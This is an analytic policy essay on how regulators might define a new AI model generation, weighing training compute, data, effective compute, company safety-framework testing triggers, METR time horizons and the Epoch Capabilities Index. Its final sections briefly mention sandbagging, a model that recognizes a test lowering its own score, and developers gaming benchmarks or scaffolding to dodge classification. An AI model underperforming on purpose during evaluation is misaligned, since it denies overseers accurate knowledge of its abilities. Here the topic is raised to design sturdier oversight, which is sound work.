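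Many developers also deliberately train far past the compute-optimal point. Erdil explains that a company expecting to spend heavily on answering users can save money overall by training a smaller model for longer, because each answer then costs less. As a result, the smaller models in a family can train on more tokens than the larger ones. The K2-Horizon models with 3.7 billion and 7 billion parameters trained on about 22 trillion tokens, compared with 15.1 trillion for the flagship. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens and V4-Pro on 33 trillion, although Pro took nearly four times the compute.

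It can be hard to tell whether a mixture-of-experts model is past that point. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 22 tokens per parameter, which looks almost exactly optimal, but on 400 per active parameter.

Data quality is a more serious problem for this measure, since better data can justify using less of it. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the 2022 result, cites evidence that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower when the data is better. A developer that filtered its text more carefully might improve its model while using fewer tokens, and a regulator relying on the token count would mistake the improvement for a decline.

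Synthetic data, which is text that a model has written, makes the token count even less informative. Meta used none from other language models in pre-training Llama 3.1, while Arcee's Trinity Large used more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens out of 17 trillion, and K2-Horizon's developers produced about 10 trillion. Much of this text rewrites or elaborates on existing sources. In an extreme case, the French company Pleias trained its small model Baguettotron on 200 billion synthetic tokens derived from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, or about 4 million tokens per article. Treating those as equivalent to 200 billion tokens of independent human writing would be strange. But synthetic text can be valuable, for example when it spells out reasoning that the source leaves implicit. Producing it also takes compute that 6ND leaves out. Whether a rule should count that compute is a separate question.

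Token counts are hardly suited to measuring reinforcement learning. To train K2-Horizon 375B to search or use tools, its developers had the model act in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, scored the outcome automatically and adjusted the model to favor what had worked. The developer supplies tasks and a way to score them, and the model generates most of the text itself. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI created 51.2 million sandboxes, or isolated computer environments, to train and evaluate Kimi K3, its large 2026 model, and a count of pre-training tokens would not reflect them.

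### How much progress comes from better data

Researchers often express the value of better data as a compute multiplier. If a model trained on dataset A reaches a given benchmark score with half the compute that dataset B requires, A has a multiplier of 2 relative to B. They have to use benchmark scores rather than loss because, as *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) points out, easier text gives a lower loss whatever its quality.

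*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports average multipliers of 1.27 to 2.42 for its method of choosing training text over other methods. On a logarithmic scale, that equals 0.1 to 0.4 of a tenfold step in compute. This method alone therefore falls well short of a generation, though gains of this size matter commercially and several together could add up to a full step.

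Pre-training also leaves a lot of the value in existing data unused. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) describes an experiment in which models could look up passages from the pre-training data while answering MMLU questions. This improved results as much as increasing compute by a factor of 4.9 on average, and 2.9 for the largest model. Two models trained on the same number of tokens could therefore have learned quite different amounts from them.

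The contribution of better data to overall progress is harder to estimate. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier to training compute. Away from the frontier, other factors mattered much more, and some developers of smaller models were up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others.

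Data may still explain more than a fifth of frontier performance, because Mertens and colleagues calculated compute as 6ND, which counts any benefit from more tokens as a benefit of compute. Nor do they separate the benefits of better tokens from those of fine-tuning, engineering skill and other differences between developers or models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most measured efficiency gains to two changes: the adoption of the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) and the move from Kaplan's ratio to Chinchilla's. But it acknowledges that the role of data still needs much more work. Nobody yet has a reliable figure for data quality that a regulator could put into a formula.

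### What a data criterion could do

Data is more useful as a warning that something has changed than as a measure of how much. According to *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, a survey of early-2026 models, Moonshot AI built Kimi K2.5 by training its text model, Kimi K2, on about 15 trillion further tokens of mixed images and text, keeping a similar design. Total training compute roughly doubled, so a tenfold rule would not have registered a step, even though the new model could process images. A rule based on new kinds of data would have caught the change, and could have done so in advance, because a developer has to assemble its data before training on it.

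Developers can answer such questions without revealing much. Microsoft AI (2026) describes the training data of its MAI-Thinking-1 model as "clean, enterprise-grade data" and says the model was not trained on the outputs of third-party models, a practice called distillation. An inspector with access to the company's records could test the claim about distillation, but the description of the data is too vague to check. A regulator could require similar answers about images, synthetic text, users' conversations and reinforcement-learning environments.

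The list of kinds of data would have to be short. The main K2-Horizon pre-training collections contain 24 subsets, and developers adjust their mixtures with every model, so a rule triggered by any new source would flag nearly every release. Even a well-chosen list could not measure how much a model had advanced. A new kind of data may add little, and a developer can make a large advance by training a bigger model on the same mixture. A new entry on the list is a good reason to test a model before release, but it should not by itself make the model a new generation.

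## Effective compute and the company testing rules built on it

Counts of operations and tokens both miss improvements in method. If a developer learns to train an equally good model with a third of the operations and then spends its whole budget anyway, its next model will be better even though its training compute has not changed. Effective compute is an attempt to count such improvements in the same unit as raw computing power. It is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date:

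E = A × C

C is the actual training compute, and A is how many times more compute the reference method would have needed for the same result. In the example A is 3, so a run of 10^26 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example of a year's progress in which compute and efficiency each grow threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. The figures are illustrative, not measured. At ninefold growth per year, a fourfold step takes ln 4 / ln 9 years, or about 7.6 months, and a tenfold step takes 12.6 months. If only compute counted, the tenfold step would take just over two years. A regulator who switched from compute to effective compute without raising the multiple would therefore count new generations about twice as often.

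### How researchers estimate it

To estimate A, a researcher trains models of several sizes with the older method, fits a curve of loss against compute, and then measures how far along that curve the old method would have to go to match a model trained with the new one. If the scaling law L(C) = aC^b + c fits the old method, the compute it would need is:

C_old = ((L_new − c) / a)^(1/b)

Dividing C_old by the compute that the new model actually used gives A.

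Suppose that b is −0.05 and that the new method leaves 5.3 percent less reducible error than the old one at equal compute. The old method would then need about 3 times as much compute (0.947^(−20)) to catch up. Because the exponent is so large, a small mistake in the fitted curve changes this multiple a lot. It would be 3.9 if b were −0.04 and 2.5 if b were −0.06.

Multiplying the gains that a developer has recorded for each separate improvement is not a substitute for the curves, because the product can overstate the combined gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments that measured several improvements one at a time, and the product of their gains was 21.7. When the researchers combined the same improvements in one model, the gain was 7.9.

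The paper also found that some gains depend on scale. It compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design for language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the paper's figure for 2023, the compute gain from switching to an early Transformer is a factor of 352. That is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters. But if the general pattern is right, a method has no single value of A. A small developer would gain less from adopting it than a large one, and an official list of multipliers for known improvements would be wrong for many of the models it covered.

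### How fast methods improve

The best-known historical estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who concluded in 2024 that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* could reconstruct a gain of only 3,360 times over the same period, or about 2.1 times a year. That figure applies only to large training runs, and for a developer with very little compute, the paper estimates a total gain of less than 100 times.

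Studies of recent models also differ. Mertens and colleagues, whose data span about two and a half years, found that improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency 7.5-fold, while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. The efficiency gain averages about 2.3-fold a year and excludes improvements that individual companies kept to themselves.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates of efficiency growth and arrived at 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The main estimate tracks the inference compute that open-weight models need to reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test, which has fallen about 3.2-fold a year. The other three concern training efficiency. Inference and training efficiency need not improve together, since training a small model past the compute-optimal point makes inference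 more efficient but training less efficient.

Effective compute answers, in principle, the objection that raw compute barely reflected the progress of the two and a half years after GPT-4, but the number of generations it gives depends on how fast methods improved. If they improved 2.5 times a year, a model with three times GPT-4's compute at the end of that period had about 30 times its effective compute, or one and a half tenfold steps. At 1.5 times a year the multiple is about 8, which is less than one step, and at 7.5 times a year it is about 460, or 2.7 steps. The published estimates therefore allow anything from no new generation to two.

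### Counting orders of magnitude

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log E = log A + log C

A forecaster can therefore add up the orders of magnitude expected from better methods and from more computing power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized this method in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected about half an order of magnitude a year from each source. He estimated that GPT-4 had 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-2, and that the best models would gain about 5 more by the end of 2027. He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as teaching a model to reason at length or use tools. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken models from barely coherent text to high exam scores, so he argued that another step of that size could plausibly produce systems able to do the work of an AI researcher.

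Aschenbrenner's count has held up well so far. Epoch AI finds that compute grows by a factor of 5 a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, which is somewhat more than he assumed. Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which is somewhat less. Together they give 1.1 a year, which would add up to about 5.2 orders of magnitude between GPT-4's release and the end of 2027. This is still an extrapolation, and the range for efficiency alone could raise the total by more than two orders of magnitude or lower it by about one.

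The forecast about AI research also looks much more accurate than many readers would have guessed in 2024. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 investigating progress at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

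The argument is weakest where it converts orders of magnitude into abilities. The five orders of magnitude after GPT-4 may not add as much ability as the five before it. Some of the gains also came from reasoning models, which fit Aschenbrenner's category of unhobbling better than his count of effective compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises a further problem. If the largest gains in efficiency appear only at larger scale, the two terms in the sum are not independent, and slower growth in computing power would also slow the measured progress in methods.

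### Multiples as triggers for testing

AI companies used effective compute in their voluntary safety frameworks to set when a developer should retest a model for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Anthropic chose a fourfold increase.

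The next table shows how often each multiple would require a test. The first row uses Anthropic's illustrative rate, and the others combine Epoch AI's growth rate for compute with the low, central and high values of Tadepalli's range for efficiency.

| Yearly growth in compute × efficiency | Effective compute per year | 2× (OpenAI) | 4× (Anthropic) | 6× (Google DeepMind) | A tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
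| 3 × 3 | 9× | 3.8 months | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 12.6 months |
| 5 × 1.5 | 7.5× | 4.1 months | 8.3 months | 10.7 months | 13.7 months |
| 5 × 2.5 | 12.5× | 3.3 months | 6.6 months | 8.5 months | 10.9 months |
| 5 × 7.5 | 37.5× | 2.3 months | 4.6 months | 5.9 months | 7.6 months |

All three multiples are smaller than a tenfold step. The companies wanted to test before a model had changed enough to be dangerous, not to define a generation, so they needed several tests within each one.

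Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is the most detailed of these rules. It took effect in May 2025 and required a comprehensive assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one that had received one. A model qualified if its performance on automated tests in risky domains had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out its abilities had accumulated. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order an assessment when neither condition was met.

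The rule compared each model with the last fully tested one, so a developer could not avoid a test by advancing in many small steps. Anthropic also planned to track effective compute during pre-training, so the trigger could apply well before release. If a model had barely passed its assessment, the officer could limit further training to less than the default fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

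The calendar condition existed because Anthropic had no metric for improvements made after pre-training. It probably mattered more often than the fourfold condition, because effective compute would have to grow more than 16-fold a year to increase fourfold in less than six months, and only the last row of the table shows growth that fast. It also covered the kind of progress that was becoming most important. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though it required much more inference compute. That gain is a full generation step under a tenfold rule, but a measure based only on the pre-trained model would not have included it.

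### What replaced the multiples

Anthropic had already found its original rule hard to follow. The 2023 policy required tests at least every three months and a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed would still be safe after a further sixfold increase in effective compute. Because this buffer was larger than the fourfold increase allowed between tests, a model that passed one test should not have been able to reach a dangerous level before the next. In an account of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that it finished one round of tests three days late and then extended the three-month interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also concedes that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on rough predictions because its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence.

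The 2024 revision dropped the buffer but kept the fourfold trigger, which a complete rewrite in February 2026 then removed. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Under section 3.1, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its released models and on any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed. It also does so within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy does not set a numerical threshold for "significantly".

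The other two companies made similar changes. OpenAI dropped its multiple in April 2025 and applied its framework to each new frontier model it planned to release, and to unexpectedly capable updates. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework called for a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, and again when a later version of the model performed materially better.

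These rules have an advantage over a multiple of effective compute because a company can consider everything that makes a model more capable, including reasoning, tools and fine-tuning. But outsiders can hardly ever show that a company broke them. If Anthropic decides that a model is only moderately more capable, outsiders can't use any published figure to prove it wrong. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by a research institute on AI governance, welcomes the Risk Reports for improving transparency but says they still rely largely on self-reporting. The institute also thinks honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company will not keep.

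The fixed interval is the only part of the new rule that anyone can check, but it allows larger increases in effective compute when progress speeds up. At Anthropic's illustrative rate, effective compute grows threefold in six months. If the pace doubled, it would grow ninefold in the same time, more than twice the increase the old trigger allowed.

### Doubled progress and three undefined generations

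Version 3.4 still uses effective compute to define a danger threshold. Anthropic will consider its research dramatically accelerated if aggregate capabilities progress twice as fast as both the rate it would expect and the fastest extended progress it saw before AI contributed much, and if automation is a plausible cause. Twice as fast means two years' progress in one, so in Anthropic's example, a baseline of 9-fold growth a year would become 81-fold.

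If computing power still grows threefold a year, efficiency has to grow 27-fold a year for the total to reach 81-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, methods must improve three times as fast as before, rather than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) reaches a similar figure of 2.5 to 3 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

A footnote specifies a period of "at least three model generations" for "extended progress", but the policy never defines a model generation, a term this kind of rule was supposed to make precise. The choice of definition could change the result. By OpenAI's product numbers, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 were three generations, and they appeared within five months. If a generation is a hundredfold increase in training compute, three take almost nine years at present growth rates. A brief burst of progress raises a five-month average far more than a nine-year average,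 so shorter generations will tend to raise the baseline and make double that baseline harder to reach. A company that wanted to avoid crossing the threshold would have a reason to count more of its releases as generations.

Anthropic and outside experts already disagree about whether the company has crossed the threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic told investors in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of July 15 had crossed the early warning threshold, although METR agreed with Anthropic that their catastrophic risks were low. These disagreements are partly about measurement. METR's estimate of a doubled pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending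 on how it analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. Since METR's estimate is this uncertain even with unusual access to the company, a regulator should not expect to do much better from public data.

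### How rough a trigger can be

The main objection to effective compute is that its value depends on choices with no obviously right answer, such as which method to use as the reference. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes a hypothetical series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. Both calculations are correct, so a developer that could pick its own reference could report rapid progress to investors and none to a regulator.

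The choice of benchmark also matters. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the highest score that models typically reach at a given amount of pre-training compute, using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of six benchmarks, the limits fitted to earlier models still described later ones well, but the limit for mathematical reasoning kept rising. A regulator would therefore find little change in A over the same years using one of the four stable benchmarks, but steady improvement using the mathematics test.

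Defenders of the old company rules can reply that a trigger for testing doesn't need an accurate value as long as it goes off early enough. They can argue that since a missed danger is worse than an unnecessary test, the company should set the multiple low and accept false alarms. I find this mostly convincing. Version 2.2 was sensible in this respect, because any one of its three conditions was enough to require a test, so a bad estimate of effective compute could not by itself delay testing for long.

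But false alarms mean extra testing. If an estimate of effective compute can be too low by a factor of 2.2, the average error Epoch AI found when it inferred raw compute from benchmark scores, the company would have to test whenever its estimate showed a 1.8-fold increase to be sure of catching every true fourfold increase. At Anthropic's illustrative rate, it would test about every three months, the schedule Anthropic abandoned because the tests were too rushed. Instead of requiring such frequent tests, a regulator could reduce the error by fixing the reference model and a set of benchmarks in advance and using whichever benchmark showed the largest gain.

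The reply is much less helpful for other kinds of rule. A limit on when the next generation may begin training has to rely on a forecast of A from small runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* warns that the most important improvements may look modest at small scale, so the forecast could be too low just when a new method is about to produce a large step. A low multiple would compensate, but it would also hold back runs that produced no such step, which is a far greater burden than a few weeks of testing. A low multiple is the wrong precaution for a rule that frees old models once newer generations appear, because each false alarm would free a model from oversight too soon.

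## Capability gain as the measure of a step

Compute, data and effective compute are proxies for what a model can do, which is what most rules are meant to address. A regulator could instead measure ability directly and declare a new generation whenever the best model had improved by a set amount. This rule would count progress from any source, including the reasoning models that measures of training compute mostly missed. But ability has no natural unit like the FLOP, so the regulator would have to choose a scale before deciding how large a gain to require.

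### Measuring the steps people already recognize

One way to decide how much gain makes a generation is to measure past steps that most people would call generations. Epoch AI compared the gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with those from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but it could not use the same benchmarks for both. Most tests on which GPT-3 scored above a trivial level were saturated before GPT-5 came out, meaning the best models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them. OpenAI's o3 scored 93 percent on MMLU, and its smaller o4-mini scored 99 percent on HumanEval. Since GPT-4 already had 86.4 percent on MMLU, no later model could gain more than 13.6 points there, however much better it was.

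Epoch AI therefore chose separate benchmarks for each step, using tests that people in the field cited widely between the two releases and that were hard for the earlier model. Both steps look dramatic by this method. For the second step, one of the tests was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4 scored 31 percent on it and GPT-5 scored 85 percent, according to Epoch AI's benchmark data.

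That result is partly guaranteed, because a test that the earlier model fails has the most room for improvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that its comparison is subjective and needs a more thorough statistical analysis. It counted raw percentage points, although a rise from 90 to 95 percent is arguably harder than one from 50 to 55. On three of the tests, it had no results for the original GPT-4 and used later versions instead, including a GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024. Those versions were probably stronger, so the real gain was probably larger than reported.

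Epoch AI compared GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 using METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. If people consider each of these steps a generation, a gain of about 25 to 36 times is a reasonable candidate for the definition. This definition would count GPT-5 as a full step, even though OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5.

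### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization arrives at these figures. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on each task six times, using software that gives the model tools and sets limits on time and tokens. Finally, it fits a curve to the results:

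log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task and t is the time the task takes a person. α reflects the model's overall strength, and β is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is:

t = 2^(α/β)

Horizons are measured in human working time, and the model itself usually finishes several times faster. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so Epoch AI's multiples imply about 5.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 9 seconds for GPT-3. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task.

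The measure also covers a narrow kind of work. METR's tasks come mostly from the same three technical fields, need no knowledge of a particular project, and have answers that a computer can score. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire, not by someone who already knows the project. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

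The error bars have become very wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, while the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 4.6 doublings. A regulator could therefore hardly have told whether Opus 4.6 was a small advance on its predecessor, which was estimated at about five hours, or most of a new generation.

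The cause is again saturation. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). In its February progress report, METR already described the larger set as nearly saturated. When METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it could only put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, because just 5 of the 228 tasks were that long (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*).

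A small number of tasks can also distort the curve. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original test set, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet received a horizon of 59 minutes although it succeeded at nearly 60 percent of tasks lasting one to two hours. It had failed every task lasting two to four hours, and the fitted curve had to pass between the two results. By the critique's count, as few as 14 tasks fell in the range that decided such comparisons, so a developer could raise its model's horizon considerably by training on similar problems.

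### Why a ratio is safer than a level

A generation rule needs only the ratio between two horizons, which is more reliable than either horizon alone. If METR overestimates the human time for every task by the same factor, the error cancels when one model's horizon is divided by another's. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

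Errors that affect some models more than others do not cancel when the models are compared. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modeling mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones. The correction lowered some recent models' estimates by up to 20 percent, or about a third of a doubling. That is too small to create or erase a 25-fold step, but it could decide whether a borderline gain counts as one.

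Equal multiples of time horizon may not represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 models and replaced log₂ t in METR's formula with a flexible curve. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's time horizon falls within that 2-to-30-minute range, so the multiple separating it from GPT-5 might seem to overstate the gain in ability.

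However, Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it to time, and these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly after rescaling. This suggests that METR's ratios are a fair guide to gains in ability even where the horizons are poor estimates of task length. If so, the multiples of 36 and 25 are fairly reliable as measures of improvement, equivalent to about 5.2 and 4.6 doublings of equal size in ability. A regulator who later adopted a more accurate curve would also have to recalculate the multiple, because 25-fold on the new scale would be a different amount of progress. The curve could also have undiscovered flat or steep regions at longer task lengths.

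### How long a step takes

If the time horizon doubles every d months, a k-fold gain takes:

T = d × log₂ k

A 25-fold gain is about 4.6 doublings. METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The next table compares a 25-fold step at that pace with the two historical ones.

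| Step | Gain in time horizon | Doublings | Months per doubling | Length of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 36× | 5.2 | 6.4 | 33 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 25× | 4.6 | 6.2 | 29 months |
| A 25-fold step at the latest pace | 25× | 4.6 | 3.6 | 17 months |

A tenfold step in training compute also takes about seventeen months at present. The match is a coincidence of current growth rates, and if AI keeps speeding up AI research, the capability step will probably become shorter than the compute step.

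By this measure, no public model is yet a full generation beyond GPT-5. Kinniment and colleagues find that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. That is about 12 times GPT-5's horizon, or 3.6 of the 4.6 doublings in a generation. The remaining doubling would take about four more months. The comparison is rough because METR measured GPT-5 on an older set of tasks.

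### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other measure that spans many years is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI links the benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. Suppose model A scores 90 percent on an easy test and 10 percent on a hard one, and model B was given only the hard test and scored 50 percent. B is evidently stronger, and researchers can estimate its score on the easy test. The index can therefore compare models from different periods even though no single test distinguishes between them all.

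For each benchmark, the expected score s follows an S-shaped curve:

log(s / (1 − s)) = a(C − D)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. On this scale, a rise from 90 to 95 percent is a gain 3.7 times as large as a rise from 50 to 55 percent, which addresses Epoch AI's concern about raw percentage points. Benchmarks with steeper curves saturate sooner. Epoch AI finds that saturation usually takes one to three years, so a typical benchmark lasts for only about one generation step.

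An ECI point has no meaning outside the index. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the institute fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 150 is not 15 percent more capable than one at 130, just as 23 degrees Celsius is not 15 percent hotter than 20. Differences are easier to interpret. For example, GPT-5 nano, at 139, solved 8 percent of the research-level problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, while GPT-5 mini, three points higher, solved 19 percent.

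A step could be provisionally defined as the 20-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. By this definition, the gain from Sol to Astra was a fifth of a step, and the gain from GPT-5 to Astra was four-fifths. Both fractions would be smaller if a step were defined as the larger gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

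The scores are less stable than a legal definition would need. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives it 166, with Astra still ahead of it. A law with a fixed line at 165 would have classified Fable 5.1 differently depending on the edition of the index. Epoch AI has also changed its statistical method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says the new version gives better-justified uncertainty and lets users compare two models directly. This improves the index for a generation rule, which should depend on the uncertainty in the difference between two models.

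A regulator would also have to specify whose version of the index counts. Anthropic uses its own adaptation of Epoch AI's code with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to measuring the size of a leap. Calling one advance twice as large as another requires a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability, because every measure is of something related to capability, not capability itself. Better test scores are good evidence that one model is stronger than another, but they can't establish how much stronger.

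The objection is serious for anyone using the ECI or time horizons to prove that progress is accelerating. It matters less for a law, because legislators can define a step by convention, as 20 points or a 25-fold gain, and need only apply the convention consistently. They could not assume, however, that each step adds the same amount of danger.

### Where one generation ends

A capability scale measures how far apart models are but doesn't mark where one generation ends and the next begins. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports an Epoch AI analysis of which model held the highest ECI score. GPT-4 led for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead has changed 17 times since then, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. If every new leader began a generation, a two-month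 review of a generation would often finish after that generation had ended.

Part of GPT-4's reputation as a clear step therefore comes from the long gap before any other model matched it. Progress now comes in smaller, more frequent jumps from several companies. A regulator can still count steps by waiting for a model that is a 25-fold gain or 20 points beyond the last one counted. But the model that reaches this threshold will often be only slightly better than one that fell just short a few weeks earlier. In October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top ECI score, and Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1 were tied close behind. A threshold between those two scores would have put models of almost equal ability in different generations.

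A rule that requires safety tests can tolerate measurement error. But if a rule forbids the next step or exempts older models from oversight, a difference smaller than that error could determine whether a company may sell its product.

### Uneven abilities and changeable scores

A single score also hides differences between abilities. Astra led the overall ECI and set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but Fable 5.1 led the software version by 167 to 164. Which of the two would complete a step first therefore depends on the subject.

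The pace of progress varies in the same way. Epoch AI found signs of acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Work that requires judgment has improved less. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Using time horizons on checkable tasks to define a generation would therefore count a new one that people who need good judgment from a model might barely notice.

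For a safety rule, the worst case is a dangerous ability that rises while the general score stays level. Astra, for example, was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning software flaws into working attacks, although their Intelligence Index scores were nearly equal. A rule could also wrongly flag a model that gained 20 ECI points from better mathematics without becoming any more dangerous. Biology is a particular concern because Epoch AI noted in its 2025 overview of benchmark trends that models appeared to have improved notably there, although it did not yet track any tests in the field. A general measure therefore needs to be paired with separate tests of dangerous abilities, and some policy proposals would cap those abilities directly.

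A model can have several scores on the same benchmark. Epoch AI's data list Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 66, 77 and 80 percent on GPQA Diamond, most likely because the runs allowed different amounts of reasoning. The best result for its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was 55 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores therefore span 14 points, more than the 11-point gap between its lowest score and the older model's best.

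A model's measured horizon also depends on its supporting software. METR tries several kinds on a small set of practice tasks before it measures a model, and afterwards checks whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated. The process takes at least one to two weeks. A developer that wanted to avoid having its model classed as a new generation could submit it with poor software and a low limit on reasoning, and a model that recognizes a test might lower its own score. The law would have to require testing at the strongest setting users can obtain, and someone other than the developer should choose the software. The law would also need a retesting procedure, since better software can raise an old model's horizon long after release.

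### Usefulness as the scale

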